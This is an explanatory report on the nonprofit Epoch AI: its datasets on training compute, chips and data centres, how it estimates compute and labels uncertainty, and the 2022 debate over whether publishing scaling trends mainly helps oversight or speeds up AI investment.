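# Epoch AI's data on AI trends and its use by laboratories, investors and governments

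## What Epoch AI publishes and why it is contested

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on how people build artificial intelligence systems and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. It is based in San Francisco and had 21 full-time staff in 2025. Its researchers estimate how much computing power went into training a given model, how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, how much human-written text is left to train on and how fast models are improving. They publish most of this work free of charge.

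Epoch AI grew out of a volunteer project. In 2021 a handful of people began compiling records on hundreds of machine learning models because they thought the field relied too much on hype, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. A paper from early 2022 on the history of computing power in AI found a wide audience, and the group became an organisation that year. Epoch therefore gives its founding date sometimes as 2021 and sometimes as 2022. Its founding announcement listed seven members: Jaime Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu as associate director, and Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho.

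Epoch at first had no legal status of its own and operated under that of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. In early 2025 it became an independent 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities (Epoch AI, 2026). It now has its own board, made up of Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Davidson had advised Epoch at its founding while working at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is Epoch's largest donor.

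Epoch AI's mission has widened since 2022. The founders set out to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", meaning capabilities that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their intended readers were grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers who make strategic decisions about AI. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Sevilla described the aim as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, and included journalists and AI developers in the intended audience. Epoch as an organisation takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good.

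### The basic concepts

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its output improves. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Each step, such as multiplying 2.5 by 3.1, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the whole training run is the model's training compute. A chip that performed a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second would need a little over 300 years to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 such chips running constantly would need about twelve days. The largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, for the model Grok 4, took roughly fifty times as much compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often don't publish these totals, so Epoch's staff estimate many of them, either from a model's design and training data or from the hardware used and how long it ran.

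Scaling means improving AI systems by training them with more compute, data and parameters. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

A laboratory can also get more out of its existing compute through algorithmic progress, meaning software improvements that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models released years apart. Both used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. From this gap, Ho worked out that the compute needed for a given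 score had fallen by a factor of two to five each year. At a factor of three, a result that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year would take 10^24 two years later. Ho does not put much trust in any single estimate, because the published ones, with their error bars, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He also thinks the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

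The data stock is the amount of human-written text that developers could train on. Researchers count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words; in English, one token is about 0.8 words. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The largest training datasets at that time held around 10 trillion.

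Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch's staff instead convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

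Loosely, a "frontier model" is any model among the most capable at the time of its release. *AI Models*, the documentation for Epoch AI's main database, defines it more strictly as a model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. The threshold therefore rises every year. If the tenth-largest training run grows fivefold in a year, the compute needed to qualify does too. A model can meet one definition but not the other, because greater capability does not always require more training compute. In an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Epoch staff concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

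### The public datasets

The dataset that Epoch's founders released in 2022 covered a little over a hundred models. By the beginning of December 2026 the organisation maintained more than a dozen databases. These are the main ones:

- AI models. This is the oldest collection and the one most of the others grew around, with over 3,700 machine learning models from 1950 to the present, by the November 2026 count in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A record holds publication details, training compute, parameters, dataset size and hardware, together with notes on the evidence.
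- Chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* brings together estimates of sales, a catalogue of more than 180 types of AI chip, and an explorer added in October 2026 that uses customs records to work out which countries the chips end up in. Separate databases cover who owns the chips and, since companies rent a good deal of capacity from one another, how much computing power five leading developers use.
- Data centres. Staff identify and measure sites from satellite images and building permits. The newest count in Epoch AI's *Data centers* is 99 sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. An older list holds over 500 computing clusters.
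- Companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers data on revenue, funding, staff and compute, as well as a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Benchmarks. These are standard tests of what models can do, and Epoch collects scores on more than 40 of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the scores into a single number for each model that has at least four. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

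Epoch AI also publishes smaller collections, including surveys of how Americans use AI at work and a database on the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 people.

Epoch releases its data under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone use, copy and redistribute it for any purpose as long as they credit the source. The models database is a plain spreadsheet file that Epoch updates daily, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) includes a few lines of code that load it from a public link. The licence does not cover the private reports Epoch writes for some clients, or most problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which it keeps secret. It also excludes Epoch's satellite photographs, which belong to commercial suppliers, as Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation that draws on Epoch's numbers, notes for its users.

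Epoch's figures are free to access but imprecise. Its staff label each record in the models database by how far off it could be: "confident" entries should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30, in either direction. A speculative entry of 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Such estimates are good enough for drawing a trend across hundreds of models but are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal limit.

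### Who gains from a public figure

Suppose Epoch's growth figure is right and the compute used to train leading models keeps growing about fivefold a year. An official drafting a rule for models above a certain amount of compute can estimate how soon it will cover dozens of developers instead of a few. An investor can use the same figure to forecast demand for chips and decide how much to invest. A laboratory can use it to guess what its rivals will train next year and plan a run large enough to keep up. Because the same public data serves all three, people disagree about whether publishing it mainly helps society prepare for AI and govern it or mainly helps those who build and finance AI go faster.

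Sevilla answers that, by default, most information about AI stays with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. If so, those outsiders learn the most from publication. This seems right for a laboratory's own figures, since OpenAI, for example, already knows how many chips it rents. It is less convincing for figures about competitors or the whole industry, where a laboratory is an outsider too. Investors are also outsiders, almost by definition, and any extra money they put into AI companies buys more chips.

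Sevilla wrote that many of Epoch's projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence", and that it would continue projects that advance AI or slow it down as long as their main purpose was public understanding. Epoch's staff sometimes state what the data is for. They describe the chip sales estimates as a way to understand AI progress and its effects on society, and Epoch recommends against using its ownership figures to judge companies' assets. The licence does not require users to follow this guidance.

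Epoch's work rests on a premise that Sevilla states openly, that people will on average make better decisions if everyone knows more about AI. A commenter on LessWrong, replying to the copy of Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* posted there, accepted this as a reasonable default but doubted it, because Epoch's employees must be among the best-informed people on the subject and three of them had just made what the commenter considered a terrible decision. The remark came soon after Besiroglu and three other employees had left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. One episode cannot settle a claim about averages, but the objection reveals a gap in the argument. Better information helps people pursue the aims they already have, and readers of Epoch's data do not all have the same aims.

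### Citation, payment and changed decisions

How much any of this matters depends on whether Epoch's figures influence anybody. Influence could mean that someone cited a figure, paid for a figure or a study, or made a different decision because of one.

Citations are the easiest evidence of use to find. In its report on 2024, Epoch listed the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, among those who had cited its data, along with the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency followed in 2025. A citation proves that the writer saw the figure, but they may well have already made up their mind and looked for a number to support it. Totals are weaker evidence. Epoch's staff counted more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports for 2024, but a year later they counted 107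 for 2025 and described that as double the year before, so they must have changed what they count as notable.

Payment is better evidence of demand for Epoch's work, particularly because Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. In 2025 it carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations for clients that included AI companies, public bodies and investment firms. But payment doesn't show how clients used the results, some of which are private. Paying clients can also influence the research. When choosing clients, Epoch's staff consider whether they will have full editorial independence over publishable work, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. That independence protects Epoch's conclusions more than its choice of topics.

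Showing that a figure changed a decision requires knowing what the person would have done without it, which people seldom record. The closest evidence in Epoch's own material comes from replies to its 2025 user survey. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that the expected timing of advanced AI was a key question for its AI grantmaking, and that its analysis of that question had often used numbers from Epoch's reports. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a policy group, said that a report relying heavily on Epoch's cluster database had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Both have direct knowledge of what they describe, which gives their accounts some weight. However, Epoch chose which replies to publish, in a document that asked readers for donations, and Muehlhauser works for its main funder.

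Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came closest to describing an effect inside a laboratory. He wrote that his colleagues were using Rosetta Stone, a method that puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale, to understand the company's unreleased models, and that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making". Google DeepMind had commissioned the paper on the method and its researchers had helped to write it, so this is also a case of a laboratory paying for research. Shah did not name a decision that the method had changed.

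## 2021 to 2022: the first dataset of training compute

Epoch's database began as a spreadsheet of parameter counts. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón gathered the counts for 139 machine learning systems dating from 1952 to 2021. They started with parameters partly because developers usually publish the number or describe a model well enough for an outsider to work it out, according to Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. After they released the data, Sevilla asked for volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum. Volunteers would have to attend weekly meetings, read the papers he assigned and record their details in a spreadsheet.

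Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computing a model took, because they leave out how much data it processed. DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and its later model Chinchilla had only 70 billion, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute for each. The volunteers therefore moved on to training compute. The best-known figure at the time came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

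In February 2022 six of the group, each at a different university or institute, published a longer history, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). It covered 123 systems, compared with the 15 that Amodei and Hernandez had used. In the public spreadsheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), Epoch credits 20 people with collecting the data.

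### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers publish a model's training compute. When a developer doesn't, the researchers estimate it with one of two methods from the appendix to OpenAI's analysis.

One is to count the operations. To process a token, a language model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. In a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, this "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a "backward pass", which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because for each layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That makes two operations forward and four backward, so:

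training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 3.14 × 10^23. The formula also works for a much larger model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25. An outsider who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can therefore closely match the developer's figure. These matches don't independently confirm the formula, since the developers may well have used it themselves.

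For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters. If a developer trains a model on the same text several times, each pass counts.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* works through the case of Image GPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI had written that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The calculation goes as follows:

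- 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds.
- At the V100's peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, that would be 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.
- At 30% utilisation, it is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Only the 2,500 days came from OpenAI. The peak speed came from Nvidia's datasheet, but it depends on the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. The researchers had to guess both the format and the utilisation. They assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company would probably have used them. Nvidia gives the newer H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones, so confusing the two doubles or halves the estimate. Utilisation varies by a similar amount. Epoch's researchers collected published figures ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so assuming 30% for LaMDA would have produced an estimate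 just over half the correct one.

For this reason Epoch's staff prefer to count operations when they have enough information. For the few models where the researchers could try both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's analysts got closer results for AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, with about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP from counting operations and 5.0 × 10^17 from the hardware.

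### The three eras

Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. A straight line on such a chart means steady exponential growth. They divided the history into three trends, two of which overlap in time. The last column of the table converts each trend's doubling time into yearly growth.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
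|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

To calculate the intervals, they resampled their data 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates.

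The change around 2010 is the firmest result. Before then, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, as one would expect if researchers were simply using better computers as they became available. Growth of more than fourfold a year is far too fast for that, so developers must also have been using more chips or running them for longer. Starting the second trend line in 2012, the more usual date for the start of deep learning, instead of 2010 makes almost no difference.

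The large-scale trend is much less certain. It starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and consists of models from companies that spent far more than was usual at the time. The researchers first chose these models by eye and then looked for a statistical cut-off that would reproduce the choice. Looser cut-offs gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months, so the slope does not depend much on where the cut-off falls. But that doesn't show that the models form a separate group. The paper gives the gap between them and the rest as 10 to 100 times in its abstract, but as two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) in its conclusion. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

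Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain why OpenAI had found much faster growth. When they restricted their own data to September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Either growth slowed after that period, or OpenAI's analysts had made it look faster than it was by mixing ordinary models with a few exceptionally large ones. Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second explanation, which depends on treating the exceptionally large models as a separate category.

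### The growth rate since 2022

In May 2024, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth in training compute as four to five times a year. The rate for notable models since 2010 was 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Data from after the 2022 paper gave a rate of 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of new models were only a weak test of whether the old trend had continued.

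The update also replaced the large-scale category with the ten largest training runs to date. Training compute for these frontier models had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010, but with strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018. The slowdown fits rather better with the explanation that the researchers had set aside in 2022. Epoch's staff suggested, though not confidently, that early experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

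AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used enormous amounts of compute for their time, and Epoch's staff left them out of the preferred analysis as unusual cases. Excluding them raises the estimate of frontier growth after the slowdown from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 390 and the higher one by about 1,300.

The start date affects the estimated growth rate most for language models. From June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), the training compute of language models grew 9.5 times a year. But these models started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. After they caught up, around mid-2020, the training compute of the largest language models grew about five times a year. Someone who extrapolated from the full period would have forecast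 growth almost twice as fast as that.

As a test, Epoch's staff projected training compute from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of five times a year gives 3 × 10^25, and their estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, lies between the two. The growth rates came from data that included the later models, which makes the match less impressive. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had to consider growth of three to seven times a year, which puts GPT-4 between about 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

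Epoch AI's newest estimate, from November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. This is close to the 2024 figure. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. Over four years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 256 and sixfold growth by almost 1,300, so even this fairly narrow interval leaves a wide range for long forecasts.

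### Which models count

All these trends depend on which models the researchers include. In 2022 a system qualified as a "milestone" if its paper had over 1,000 citations, if it was historically important, if it clearly advanced the state of the art or if someone had deployed it in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for those.

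Epoch has since changed the rules. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the database as of June 2026, sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and lets staff add models at their discretion. It also counts a model as notable if training cost over $1 million, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Training cost depends heavily on compute, so a model can now qualify because it used a lot of compute, and the cost threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. A trend line fitted to the notable models will therefore partly reflect this rule. The problem should be smaller for the top ten models, which staff pick by compute alone.

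Many smaller models are missing. Epoch AI warned that the number of published models at levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, could easily be four times higher than its projections. Sevilla and colleagues had considered how such gaps would affect their results. If obscure models were missing equally from every period, adding them would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. But obscure models from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1970s, so a larger sample could also change the slope. In June 2026, only 215 of the database's 3,545 models dated from before 2010.

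### Undisclosed models and confidence labels

The 2022 paper drew mostly on academic publications, which tend to give technical details. Companies have since kept the details of many leading models secret. For GPT-4, Epoch's staff relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. When even such reports are missing, they can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then use the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because they are derived from that relationship, and Epoch marks them so that users can filter them out.

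The database labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative", depending on how much the staff had to assume. An estimate is still "confident" if they had to guess only the utilisation. MedBERT, a medical language model, is a harder case because its developers reported training it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative". Taken literally, that label means its training compute could be anywhere from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, only twice GPT-3's, to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

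According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024, so even if the staff judge their uncertainty perfectly, about one "confident" entry in ten will be off by more than a factor of three. Each label describes the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a "speculative" record may contain a good compute estimate.

Random errors largely cancel out in a trend across hundreds of models, but shared errors can distort it. For example, the trend would look too steep if Epoch's staff consistently overestimated the compute behind secret models, which are mostly recent. The 2022 intervals do not account for shared errors, and they are based on the assumption that estimates were off by at most a factor of two, which is less than Epoch now allows for a "confident" entry.

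Epoch makes its estimates easy to check. Staff explain their reasoning in the notes for each entry and invite corrections by email. Sevilla and colleagues reported receiving few corrections after publishing the dataset, which could mean that it had few mistakes or that few people had looked for them. The changelog records changes to definitions and presentation, but not revisions to individual models' entries.

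### What training compute leaves out

The 2022 dataset counts only the final training run. Developers usually train a model several times with different settings before settling on one version, but they seldom report how much compute this takes. The totals therefore understate the compute used to develop a model, by an amount that outsiders can't easily estimate.

Multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens in its original training text leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, score and adjustment. A language model trained this way generates many attempts at each task, and every token of every attempt takes compute. Epoch's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and defines it broadly enough that it could include some reinforcement learning. The two AlphaGo systems that Epoch's staff excluded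 as unusual had used most of their compute on simulated games. Generating practice material has since become an ordinary part of training language models, so the exclusion is harder to defend for forecasts than it was for describing the 2010s.

Training compute also excludes inference, the running of a finished model, which OpenAI noted in 2018 already made up most neural network computing. Inference has mattered more to what models can do since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Some of that gain probably comes from compute used for reinforcement learning and longer answers, neither of which the basic formula includes. Epoch now tracks inference separately,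 and in November 2026 it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

### The first readers

The paper quickly reached people outside machine learning. When Epoch AI announced its founding in 2022, it said that Our World in Data (a website that charts long-term global trends), The Economist and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) had already featured the work. The announcement did not mention any decisions made because of the paper, which was then only a few months old.

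## June 2022: the case for open publication and the first objection

On 27 June, Epoch's founders announced their organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022). The forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that companies will build very powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. The first comments were friendly. Two days after the announcement, a commenter with the username ofer asked whether Epoch's research could do harm, and how Epoch decided which analyses to work on and how to communicate them.

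The commenter began the question by granting that research on the future of AI could be extremely beneficial, partly because publishing it leaves many people better informed. But getting people "more hyped about scaling up ML [machine learning] models", ofer wrote, could be counterproductive. The comment didn't explain why, but forum readers would have known the argument that enthusiasm attracts money and talent to building larger models, so dangerous abilities arrive sooner and safety researchers have less time to prepare. As an example, ofer noted that The Economist had shown the group's work under the title "The blessings of scale", in an article that Epoch's announcement linked to. The commenter did not claim that this article had done more harm than good.

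"The blessings of scale" was the title of a chart in The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022), a long briefing on the large, adaptable models that companies had begun to build products on. The chart shows the training compute of selected systems since 1950, with Sevilla and colleagues' paper as a source. It accompanies a passage on how GPT-3 outperformed its much smaller predecessor, so a reader would naturally take the rising dots to show progress.

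Much of the briefing was less enthusiastic. It quoted the investor Ian Hogarth's warning that the industry was building a supercar before inventing the steering wheel, and the linguist Emily Bender's argument that the emphasis on size would push other considerations aside. The briefing is therefore a weaker example of hype than its chart title suggests, but people often share a chart without the article, and researchers who release data for anyone to reuse can't choose the titles of charts that others make from it.

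### The publication policy

Sevilla replied the same day with two comments, one about procedure and one about principle. Epoch's policy at the time, he wrote, worked like this:

1. When someone at Epoch announced an intention to publish a paper or blog post, any staff member could object.
2. The staff then discussed the objection. If they concluded that publishing would do harm and that the harm outweighed the benefits, they did not publish.
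3. If they could not agree, they asked some of their trusted partners for advice.
4. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, deciding case by case.

An objection under this policy started a discussion but could not stop publication by itself. The policy also depended on someone inside a very small organisation noticing a problem. Sevilla did not explain how the staff compared harms with benefits, who the trusted partners were or who received the private work. The announcement named Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy as close collaborators, so they are the obvious candidates, though this is a guess.

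Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often staff had objected and how often it had made a difference. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three cases where Epoch had decided not to pursue a project or had cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. He thought the staff were generally good at spotting potential controversy early and choosing a less conspicuous framing.

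Going by these numbers, informal judgement before or during the writing did more than the formal procedure. Stein-Perlman said he had expected this. He had been surprised only that Sevilla described a procedure that began once a piece existed and ended in not publishing it, because editing seemed more likely. Sevilla agreed that most discussions would probably lead to edits. Three conversations are too few to show whether the policy would have stopped something seriously harmful.

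Outsiders could not check these decisions, because describing what Epoch had cut would have defeated the purpose of cutting it. Two days after arguing for more openness in his comment on principle, Sevilla explained, when asked, why he had downvoted Stein-Perlman's comments. He said that he wanted to discourage more conversation on the topic, and that an organisation with secret projects might have to lie if people asked about them. He added that he had been overthinking it and had withdrawn the votes.

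### Did companies need any encouragement?

In that comment Sevilla wrote that Epoch remained responsible for the effects of its work, and that he wished more people, especially in AI, would think about how publications can do harm. But he thought talk about scaling was unlikely to goad major companies into investing much more, since they already had huge incentives to invest. He also thought that people concerned with AI safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who had studied the subject longest, and that the effective altruism movement had become too reluctant to discuss such matters. He concluded only that people should be more open at the margin.

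There was good evidence in 2022 that the incentives were large. The Economist reported that American venture capitalists had put a record $115 billion into AI companies the year before, that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and that Nvidia executives were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train. The compute trend was also already known. OpenAI had publicised it in 2018, and five months before Epoch's announcement, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, had discussed how long it could last.

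Spending on training had also been rising for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and estimates that the cost of compute for a final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Almost all of that growth came before Epoch existed. For large-scale systems released since late 2015, which are closer to the work of the major companies Sevilla meant, the estimate is only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. So the biggest spenders were increasing their budgets, but could have increased them faster.

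Sevilla's answer was also narrower than the objection. He wrote about major companies, while ofer had written about "many people", which could include investors, officials, startup founders and students choosing a career. These outsiders had more to learn from a public chart than staff at Google or OpenAI did. Even a small effect can matter when the sum is very large. If enthusiasm had raised venture investment in 2021 by 0.1%, that would have meant another $115 million.

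Investment has since grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), companies are building individual data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Sevilla had predicted only that publication would add little to investment, so this growth does not refute the prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the exchange, and a product that anyone could try was surely a stronger advertisement for large models than a chart of training compute.

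The growth rate of compute is a better test than the size of the boom. If publicity about scaling had made companies scale much faster, growth should have sped up after 2022, but it hardly did. The fivefold yearly growth that Epoch estimated for frontier language models in late 2026 is about the rate it had found for the largest language models after mid-2020.

However, even steady exponential growth takes more money every year. Lohn and Musser had argued that the growth OpenAI measured, more than elevenfold a year, could not last long, and they were right about that rate. The slower trend might also have flattened if investors had lost interest. A constant growth rate is therefore evidence against the idea that publicity greatly sped up scaling, but publicity may still have helped to sustain investment.

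Epoch's later statements make the original argument harder to apply to investors. The 2022 announcement did not list investors among its intended readers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* does, and in June 2025 Sevilla wrote on behalf of Epoch AI that up-to-date data on AI trends was crucial for investment decisions. If so, it is hard to argue that publication makes little difference to investment. Both claims can be true if the data mostly helps investors choose between companies, or deters some of them, without raising total investment.

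Opponents of scaling also use Epoch's data. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) draws on it to show that the demands of ever larger models are growing faster than the available compute. The paper gives some support to both sides of the 2022 exchange. It blames an explosion in investment on the belief that bigger models are better, which is close to the mechanism that worried ofer, but it uses Epoch's numbers to argue against that belief.

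### What safety researchers gained

The claim that people working on safety would benefit was plausible from the start. Epoch had just published Anson Ho's guides to two popular models for forecasting transformative AI. One of them, biological anchors, estimates when developers will be able to afford the compute that transformative AI would need, so it depends partly on trends like those Epoch was measuring. Better data should improve such a forecast, or at least make its errors easier to find.

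But this argument supports doing the research and sharing it with the right people, not necessarily publishing it. Epoch's policy already allowed private circulation, so staff could have sent their estimates to grantmakers and safety researchers. That would have brought most of the benefit Sevilla described without the risk of a chart appearing in a magazine. To justify open publication, he needed to show an advantage that private circulation lacked.

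One such advantage is that outsiders can check the work. A user quoted in Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* had suspected errors several times, gone through Epoch's notebooks and found that the results were right. On Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a fundraising page for Epoch, a supporter described questioning its use of total instead of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch then explained the choice in a newsletter, and the supporter found the argument compelling. Both accounts come from admirers, and in both Epoch turned out to be right, so they are better evidence that outsiders examine the work closely than that they improve it. The Manifund supporter was less sure how well Epoch's work reached its intended decision-makers.

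Unlike a mailing list, publication also reaches people the researchers would not have thought to contact, a benefit Sevilla described in 2025. This is also what worried ofer, because nobody at Epoch chooses those readers or knows what they want the data for.

### How much secrecy was too much

Sevilla's remaining claim, that the AI safety community had become too cautious, was a judgement, and he gave no examples. The community was certainly cautious. People in effective altruism often used the term "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *What are information hazards?*, an explainer for that audience, says it is good that the idea is popular, but that people often failed to define it and sometimes misused it. This gives Sevilla some support, because a vague idea of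 danger can easily discourage people from publishing harmless work.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* is one stricter approach. Conjecture, a company that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted to control information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A laboratory could use a new training technique to build a better model, but a chart of past training compute contains no technique. Someone could therefore support Conjecture's secrecy and still want Epoch to publish. Any harm from a chart would come from drawing attention to scaling. Epoch's staff took that possibility seriously enough to drop or edit some of their own work.

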